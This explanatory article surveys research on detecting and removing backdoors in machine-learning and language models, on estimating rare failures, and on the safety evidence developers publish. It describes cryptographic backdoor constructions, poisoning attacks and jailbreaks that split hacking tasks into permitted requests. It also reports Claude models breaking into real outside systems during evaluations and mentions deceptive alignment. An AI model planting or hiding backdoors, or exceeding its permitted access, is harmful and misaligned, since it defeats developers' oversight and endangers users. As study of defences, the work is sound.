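3. The attacker, who now knows the trigger, chooses an altered function from the same class. It must give the opposite answer on the trigger, but may differ from the original on at most a share α of inputs.
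4. The defender receives either the original function with a fresh random input, or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which. Each case has a probability of one half.

The defender can read the function's full description and run it on other random inputs, but never sees both functions. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance.

Defence is possible only because the attacker commits to the original function before learning the trigger. An example is the class of functions that return yes on exactly one input, which has a VC dimension of 1. If the attacker knew the trigger first, they could choose an original function that returns yes on the trigger and an altered function that returns yes on some other random input instead. The defender would then see a function whose single yes is unrelated to the input they were given, and could only guess whether that input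 was the trigger. When the original function is chosen first, it almost certainly returns no on a random trigger. The attacker has to change that no to a yes, so the defender can reject any input that gets a yes.

### The threshold for a defender with unlimited computation

Christiano and colleagues prove that the best defender wins with probability 1 − Θ(Vα) or one half, whichever is larger, where Θ omits a constant factor. Their full proof shows that some defender wins at least 1 − 15Vα of the time against every attacker, and that some attacker can limit every defender to at most 1 − (V − 1)α/2. With V = 1,000 and one input in a million altered, the best defender wins between 98.5% and 99.95% of games. If the attacker may alter one input in 999, the best defender can only guess. Detection is therefore reliable only when α is far below 1/V.

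The attacker's half of the proof uses V inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The original function assigns them random labels. Changing one label gives another function in the class, and the remaining labels give no evidence of the change.

The defender's half uses voting:

1. Draw about 1/(5α) random inputs and label them with the function received.
2. From these examples alone, predict the answer to the suspect input.
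3. Repeat with fresh examples and take the majority prediction.
4. Reject the input if the function's own answer differs from the majority.

A prediction can be wrong because the examples include an input that the attacker altered. This happens at most one time in five, so the majority vote corrects it. A prediction can also be wrong because there are too few examples to determine the answer. These errors occur at an average rate of at most V divided by the number of examples. Voting may not remove them, since an input that is hard to predict from one set of examples may be hard to predict from the next. Using more examples makes these errors rarer but makes the examples more likely to include an altered input. Voting over shards of training data involves the same tradeoff, and Christiano and colleagues adapted their proof from that research.

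### The threshold at billions of parameters

The upper bound on V from Bartlett and colleagues, with explicit constants, is about 3.6 trillion for a fully connected ReLU network with 7 billion weights in 32 equally wide layers. They also construct networks with a large V, which reaches about 700 billion with 7 billion weights and at most 32 layers. But this construction stores about 100 bits of information in a single weight, while language models commonly use 16 bits per weight.

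Counting bits gives a tighter limit and also covers transformers. If B bits are enough to specify any function in a class, the class has at most 2ᴮ functions and its VC dimension is at most B. The next table applies this limit to models with 16 bits per weight. Its last two columns show what the voting proof needs for the defender to win 99% of games.

| Parameters | V at most | Largest altered share covered | Labelled inputs per vote |
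|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 112 billion | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 34 trillion |
| 70 billion | 1.1 trillion | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 340 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 16 trillion | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 4.8 quadrillion |

The guarantee weakens in proportion to the parameter count, but even in the last row it still covers some backdoors, because one that responds to a single exact long prompt can easily alter a smaller share of inputs than the share shown there. The main obstacle is computation. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the defender would have to run the model 34 trillion times for each of hundreds of votes, then apply a prediction method that takes exponential time. The theorem also covers only yes-or-no answers, such as whether a model refuses a request.

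Christiano and colleagues prove a similar result for a defence that does not relearn the function. The defender picks a random function from the class, strongly favouring those close to the one received, and rejects the input if the two functions disagree on it. The bound on failure is worse by only a logarithmic factor. They suggest approximating this defence by adding random noise to the model's weights. The resulting models would resemble the altered copies used in functional attribution.

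### What a defender can do in reasonable time

A class of functions is efficiently learnable if some algorithm can closely approximate any function in it from random labelled examples in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Christiano and colleagues prove that every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable when α is small enough, because the defender can use the learning algorithm to cast the votes.

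Defence can also be easier than learning. In a large class of completely random functions, any two functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so an attacker cannot replace one with another that differs on only a few inputs. Yet no algorithm can learn these functions efficiently.

Decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If inputs are random strings of bits, a leaf k questions deep receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them. To change the answer on the trigger, the attacker has to change it for every input that shares the trigger's leaf in both the original and the altered tree. These inputs are a tiny fraction of the total only if the trigger's leaf is deep in at least one of the trees. A random trigger rarely reaches a deep leaf in the original tree, so the deep leaf is almost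 always in the altered one.

The defender therefore only has to count the questions on an input's path through the tree. For trees with up to 1,000 leaves, flagging every input that reaches a depth of 17 or more produces at most 1% false alarms and misses at most 1% of triggers, provided the attacker alters less than one input in 10 billion. This takes one run of the tree and no learning.

Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic because they examine how a function reaches its answer. They also give an example of why these defences may be hard to extend. Two logical formulas differ on a single input, but on random inputs every gate in the altered formula receives every combination of values at least an eighth of the time, so a detector that looks for rare activity at individual gates would find nothing.

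### Where cryptography makes defence impossible

A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates, and circuits of polynomial size can carry out any efficient computation. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can detect backdoors in such circuits noticeably better than by guessing, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs with the same behaviour.

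The attacker's original function is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. After learning the trigger, the attacker makes a "punctured" key that can be used to compute every output except the trigger's. The altered function uses this key and handles the trigger as a special case, returning a wrong output stored in the function. The punctured key gives no usable information about the correct output, and obfuscation hides the special case.

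A defender with unlimited computation would win this game almost every time. If inputs are 128 bits long and the circuit takes a trillion bits to describe, the voting defence fails with a probability below 10⁻²⁵. The circuit's size therefore determines how small an alteration must be for detection to be possible in principle, while cryptography can make that detection take too long. The cryptographic result requires only that the model be large enough to contain the attacker's program, which does not take billions of parameters.

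### Undetectable backdoors

In Christiano and colleagues' game, the defender judges a particular input. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied the harder task of deciding whether a model contains a backdoor when the defender has no suspect input. In their setting, a client pays an untrustworthy company to train a classifier.

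A company that trains a model for a client can use digital signatures to add a backdoor to any model. An added signature checker treats one part of each input as a signature for the rest, and overrides the model's answer if the signature is valid. Only someone with the secret key can produce valid signatures, so nobody else can efficiently find even one input on which the model's behaviour has changed. This assumes only that one-way functions exist. Some signature checkers fit into a network four layers deep, so the model does not have to be large. However, a client who can read the weights might notice the checker.

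Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a backdoor that stays hidden from a client who reads every weight, but only for networks with one hidden layer of random, untrained features. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, which still look random but contain a secret pattern. Adding the secret to any input reverses the classifier's answer. Detecting the pattern is as hard as solving the lattice problems behind post-quantum cryptography, so no efficient method, including spectral signatures, can detect it unless those problems are easier than cryptographers believe.

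This construction has weaknesses. Anyone who sees an input before and after the company activates the backdoor can recover the secret by subtracting one version from the other. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that an attacker without the secret can efficiently find adversarial examples even stronger than the backdoor's.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to neural networks in general, even when the client can read the weights. Its theorem assumes that honest developers also obfuscate their models before release, so an unreadable model is not suspicious in itself. For language models, the attacker also needs a way to hide a message in ordinary-looking text. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions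 as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues say the required obfuscation is still far from practical. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) avoids obfuscation for pre-trained image classifiers with several layers by hiding the backdoor in random noise added to the weights.

Bogdanov and colleagues also constructed backdoors that no one can reliably detect, even with unlimited computation. Their theorem covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses m input values into w, and whose later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. No test can distinguish backdoored networks from clean ones with an advantage of more than about √(w/m), apart from logarithmic factors. For a 224 by 224 colour image compressed into 1,000 values, this bound is about 8%, and it shrinks as the image grows.

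The backdoor here is a secret vector that, when added to any input, makes the input very different but barely changes the output. Honestly trained networks of this kind also have such vectors. The theorem relies on cryptography only to prove that nobody but the attacker can find one.

### Whether training can produce such a backdoor

The constructions above require an attacker who controls the weights or the random numbers used in training. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker who can only supply labelled examples. The model has to learn from those examples which inputs are triggers. Anyone with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. A rule that is too hard to learn cannot become a backdoor this way. The argument does not depend on the parameter count or the VC dimension.

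Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one test, a list was a trigger if the number at a secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and models that a defender trained on the same number of labelled examples reached 85% to 93%. In the other test, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights and modular arithmetic. The backdoored models memorised most of their training examples, but on new lists neither they nor the defender's models did better than chance.

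The proof assumes the defender has labelled triggers, which may be the hardest thing to obtain in practice. Kaneko therefore also tried an existing program that searches a backdoored model for likely triggers. When the backdoor required several secret phrases to appear together, the defender could learn the rule from the program's suggestions if there were no more than eight phrases, but with ten, most runs failed to learn it within 10,000 examples. The result also does not protect against a developer who edits the weights directly.

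Christiano and colleagues are also concerned about backdoors that nobody plants. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post from the Alignment Research Center, where they did their research, explains that a model might behave well in training to gain an opportunity to misbehave later. The theorems apply to this only by analogy, because the situations in which such a model misbehaves are not chosen at random. The voting defence may also fail, since it relies on learning and a similar learning process produced the misbehaviour. However, a developer knows the training data and the whole training process. In the circuit attack, a defender with comparable knowledge, the original key, could easily recognise the trigger.

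### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it, just as washing your hands removes germs you cannot see. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison and gives the example of a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u, y − u, and the sum of those two answers. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time. Repeating this with 201 different values of u and taking the most common result reduces the error to below 0.1%.

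The same method can defeat a backdoor because the user never queries the model on the input the attacker chose. Randomized smoothing, by contrast, queries the model only near that input, and a malicious developer can corrupt the model's outputs throughout that neighbourhood without noticeably lowering average accuracy. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors proves that smoothing removes any backdoor whose trigger changes the input by much less than the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger change.

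Combining answers to random questions works only if the correct answers are related in a known way, as they are in addition. The 2024 proofs cover tasks where the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function with a few dominant patterns, such as a shallow decision tree. Nobody has shown that correct responses to ordinary prompts have such a structure.

Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor either. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened their backdoor in some image classifiers, but not consistently. The 2022 paper also proves that an attacker can convert any network into a somewhat larger one that computes the same function but does not change under gradient descent. A client who tried to fine-tune such a network would at least notice that training had no effect.

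## What safety assurances for frontier models can rest on

A developer who tests a model on random inputs and finds no failures can put an upper bound on its failure rate. This guarantee depends on the number of tests, not the model's size, so it is the same for a linear classifier as for a model with a trillion parameters.

### What clean tests prove

If a model passes all of n independent random tests, its developer can state with 95% confidence that it fails on at most 3/n of inputs. A model that fails on a share q of inputs has a (1 − q)ⁿ chance of passing every test, or roughly e^(−qn), which is less than 5% when q is above 3/n. Randomized smoothing relies on the same calculation when all the noisy copies of an input get the same label.

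Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* explains the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. It traces the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%. For a service that answers a billion queries a day, that allows up to 300,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take three billion tests without a failure, and a person or a program would have to judge every answer. If the judge overlooks half of all failures, the limit doubles. A single failure among the 10,000 tests would raise the limit to 0.047%.

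The tests also have to be independent. If a developer writes 100 prompts and makes 100 slight variations of each, the 10,000 results may contain little more information than 100 tests, which can't support a limit below 3%.

Real use can also differ from the tests. If 1% of real queries are of a kind the tests never included, all of that 1% could fail without contradicting the test results. The limit on the failure rate then rises from 0.03% to about 1.03%, or from 300,000 failures a day to 10.3 million.

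The limit is almost irrelevant when an attacker searches for inputs that make the model fail. A trigger of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 is one of 10⁵⁰ possible sequences, so random tests will practically never include it. The model's failure rate on random inputs could be far below 0.03% even if the trigger works every time the attacker uses it.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

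Developers can get more information from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this for requests such as how to make chlorine gas:

1. Collect between 100 and 1,000 queries that ask for the harmful information.
2. For each query, calculate the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer. The model's token probabilities reveal this even if it would almost always refuse.
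3. Take the ten highest probabilities and fit a trend to how the highest one grows with the number of queries.
4. Extend the trend to the number of queries expected after release.

The trend is a power law in the logarithm of the probability. In a hypothetical example, the most dangerous of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when the number of queries grows tenfold, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for 100,000.

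Jones and colleagues tested this on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Over a wider range of settings, 72% were, and some very large misses raised the average error to a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries instead of a trend to the top ten, had an average error of a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the trend method.

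They also found that the total risk can be high even when the risk from each query is low. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

These forecasts have no proven error bound. They assume that real queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's replies. The largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, but going from 1,000 tests to a billion queries requires a millionfold extrapolation. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue that far, but checking this directly would be impractical.

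Other methods steer the sampling towards failures and then correct the estimate for that steering. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains why this is hard. If a fixed prompt has probability μ of producing a harmful answer, such an answer appears about once in 1/μ runs. The ideal guide for the sampling would be the probability, after each token, that the answer will end up harmful. But before the first token that probability is μ, so calculating the guide requires solving the original problem of estimating μ.

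Practical methods therefore use an approximate guide. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal representations to judge which partial answers are heading towards a failure, and devotes more of the sampling budget to those. Each partial answer has a weight, which is divided among its copies. If the method makes ten copies of an answer with a weight of 1%, each copy counts for 0.1%, so the extra sampling does not inflate the estimate. In the paper's experiments on small and large models, this method was more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling.

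Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods for estimating how often a particular token would be a model's top choice on random text. The models were transformers with one, two or four layers, and the true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Methods that searched for texts that produce the token often found none and returned an estimate of zero. An earlier method avoids this by splitting each activation vector into two parts and recombining parts from different inputs, which turns 10,000 activations into 100 million. It tends to overestimate because it treats the two parts as independent when they are only uncorrelated.

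The new method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion event can be split into nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At every step, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the rare token, copies them and varies the copies slightly. It had less bias than the earlier method and usually did better when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the earlier method could do better because its errors were overestimates. The new method also samples from a fitted model of the activations, so any mistake in that model carries over to the estimate.

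All these techniques need some sign of a failure before it happens, and a backdoor may give none. If a trigger has ten tokens, an input with nine of them may look no closer to a failure than ordinary text. The cryptographic backdoors described earlier could exploit this weakness.

### The evidence that developers publish

Developers present most of their safety evidence in system cards, which accompany new models, and in risk reports, which assess the danger across a company's models. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. The two models have the same weights, but Fable 5.1, the public version, has extra classifiers that block dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, makes a structured argument about misaligned models. OpenAI published two comparable documents on GPT-6 Astra.

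The next table classifies the main evidence on jailbreaks, poisoning and backdoors. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to bypass its safeguards.

| Source | Evidence | Threat | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 99.53% harmless responses to harmful requests on its website, ± 0.08 points | Direct requests | Statistical estimate |
| Anthropic | About 74 hours and 6,500 requests by one outside team, with no universal jailbreak | Jailbreaks | Attack testing |
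| OpenAI | 91.5% refusals in cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Jailbreaks | Attack testing |
| Anthropic | Removal of duplicates and filtering of training data | Poisoning | Argument |
| Anthropic | A claim that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Backdoors, among others | Argument |

None of this evidence is a proof. The first row comes closest to a statistical bound, but its margin of error applies only to prompts like those in the test, which covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without the website's safety instructions in the surrounding text, the same model scored 94.67%, a failure rate about 11 times as high.

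The rule of three does not apply to the other tests, because the testers chose their prompts. A second outside team, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that could serve as a weapon. That result would limit the failure rate to 0.045% if the prompts were random queries, but since they were attacks, it is evidence of how much effort the defence withstood. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that could make 400 calls, see which ones the safeguards blocked and return to an earlier point in the conversation. Fable 5.1 resisted it about as well as Fable 5 did. Anthropic still writes that it does "not expect our classifiers to be perfectly robust".

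OpenAI likewise relies on offline tests and on internal and external attack testing to conclude that Astra is more robust. A refusal rate of 91.5% would be weak protection by itself. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried eight times would succeed at least once about half the time. The refusal rate does not include the effect of OpenAI's other protections, such as classifiers and restrictions on high-risk accounts.

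Some high block rates apply to only one attack. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocked one known jailbreak technique, which had prompted US export controls on the models, in over 99% of cases. That figure puts no upper limit on how often a different technique, or one adapted to the classifier, would succeed.

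There is less evidence on poisoning. The system card describes how Anthropic cleaned its data but gives no estimate of how many poisoned documents could get through. In February, Anthropic said it expected backdoors from deliberate poisoning to be especially hard to catch, according to NDTV.

Pre-release audits can also miss serious problems. Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations, and Anthropic later wrote that its audits "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. The September system card raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents.

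These ratings depend on judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the next system card, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is still low. But Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides informally whether a model has crossed a threshold, without stating which result would have changed the decision.

### Where a certificate fits into a safety case

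A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides the overall conclusion into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Developers of aircraft, railways and nuclear plants have long used safety cases. Anthropic's August report has much the same form. Its eight main claims are on topics such as the models' ability to act covertly and the safeguards that would limit the harm.

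Dividing the argument this way helps reviewers find what is missing. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report covered nine ways a model could sabotage its developer or users, including poisoning the training data of future models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed that the overall risk was low. But when METR reviewed the section on automated research in the February 2026 report, it objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

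What reviewers see can also limit a review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. Reviewers in this position can check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, but not whether the evidence is right. A certificate would be easier to review, because anyone with the data and the program could recompute it.

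Suppose a developer wants to show that outsiders did not use poisoned documents to implant a harmful behaviour. The safety case could make two claims:

1. Outsiders placed at most 250 poisoned documents in the training data.
2. No 250 documents could have implanted this behaviour.

A certificate could prove the second claim. If the developer used voting over shards, a lead of at least 501 votes would be enough. This could help the developer investigate an incident. Suppose the models had voted to run a dangerous command, with a lead that large for every token. The same command would have won even if any 250 documents had been removed from the training data, so the cause would have to be something else, such as a flaw in the training method. If the lead was smaller, the certificate would not show whether removing 250 documents could have changed the result.

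The claim also covers only the prompt that produced the command. To prove the model has no backdoor, the developer would need a certificate for every possible prompt.

The first claim needs different evidence, because the theorem assumes the limit of 250. Anyone with a website can publish more pages than that, and a limit on each user's contribution fails if the attacker opens many accounts. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that Facebook removed six billion fake accounts in 2019. The developer would have to justify the limit by how the data was sourced, filtered and stripped of near-duplicates. The developer would also have to decide which attack the limit should cover, because the more elaborate backdoor, which made an agent reliably run a malicious command, took about 500,000 poisoned documents.

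The certificate would apply to the models that voted, not to a single large model trained on all the data. For a pretraining corpus like Olmo 3's, that means 501 models of about 600 million parameters each, which are too weak for a frontier developer to accept. Differential privacy would keep a single model, but its guarantee for VaultGemma becomes vacuous at 13 poisoned sequences. Certifying fine-tuning is more practical, and the tool-choice experiment fell just one change short of the 250 needed here, but its certificates covered only the fine-tuning data.

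A developer could instead certify a smaller component, such as the filter that blocks harmful requests. The filter could consist of hundreds of small classifiers that share a pretrained base and vote. This would support the claim that no set of 250 poisoned training examples caused the filter to let a particular request through. The developer would still have to trust the base and the large model behind the filter.

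Even a filter that judged every request correctly could miss a harmful task split into permitted requests. The outside team that spent 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 reported ten cases in which its testers split a hacking task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as explaining a type of vulnerability or writing a small utility. In four of them, the testers obtained a working exploit with the help of a weaker model. Robustness certificates for individual requests would not have prevented this, because the filter was right to allow each one. Anthropic has published a list of the harms its classifiers are and are not designed to prevent, and a safety case would need further claims for any harm the classifiers are not designed to prevent.

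### How much to invest in proofs

Some researchers want safety assurances to rely much more on proofs. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose a framework that combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects on that world, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification. The proof may also give an upper limit on the probability of harm. They argue that tests cannot provide enough assurance for systems that could cause a catastrophe, because a test covers only the situations somebody thought to include.

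This approach does not always require analysing billions of weights. Suppose a model writes the control software for a power station. Proving that the model will never write unsafe software is far beyond current methods. But the developer could require the model to supply a proof that each program is safe, and install the program only if a separate checker accepts the proof. The checker never examines the model, so the parameter count doesn't matter. Finding the proof may be very difficult, but an AI could do it, and nobody would have to trust that AI because the checker would reject an invalid proof.

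The difficulty then lies in the specification and the model of the world. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbolic models, not to the world itself, and that nobody can model people, biology or society in enough detail to prove that an AI will not harm them. A proof about power station software can rely on well-understood physics, but there is no equally well-understood definition of a harmful conversation, or of a set of individually harmless answers that together enable a cyberattack.

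El-Mhamdi and colleagues are sceptical for two other reasons. First, they believe strong security requires a loss of accuracy, which they expect developers to reject as long as accuracy attracts most of the money. Second, they doubt that the usual guarantees cover the right harms. A guarantee against poisoning protects what honest contributors wrote, but they note that honest text can also be dangerous, as with outdated medical advice and historical propaganda in books. A perfectly robust training method would learn from these as faithfully as from any other honest text.

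They still want developers to pursue security research and to put it ahead of performance, and they call for a moratorium on rushed deployment in the meantime. Like the advocates of guaranteed safety, they consider today's evidence inadequate, but the two groups disagree about whether better mathematics can supply what is missing.

The case for investing in proofs is strongest where a developer can state the requirement precisely and check it without analysing the whole model, as with software, access controls or a small filter. Neither condition holds for open-ended conversation, where the case is weakest, so developers who invest in such proofs would still have to rely on attack testing for jailbreaks.

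### What European law asks for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, to have an appropriate level of robustness. Where appropriate, they must also have measures against poisoned data, poisoned pretrained components and adversarial examples. The Act does not require a proof of robustness, and Article 15 does not set a certified radius, a poison count or a maximum failure rate.

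Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 40 times as many as were used to train Olmo 3 7B. Developers of these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, and protect the models from theft and tampering.

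Developers can sign the accompanying code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply. The code calls for safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking or fine-tuning attacks. Anthropic states that its compliance framework covers the code, and the attack tests in its system card are the kind of evidence that Article 55 names. The code's examples of possible safeguards include techniques that provide high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees, but developers may choose others.
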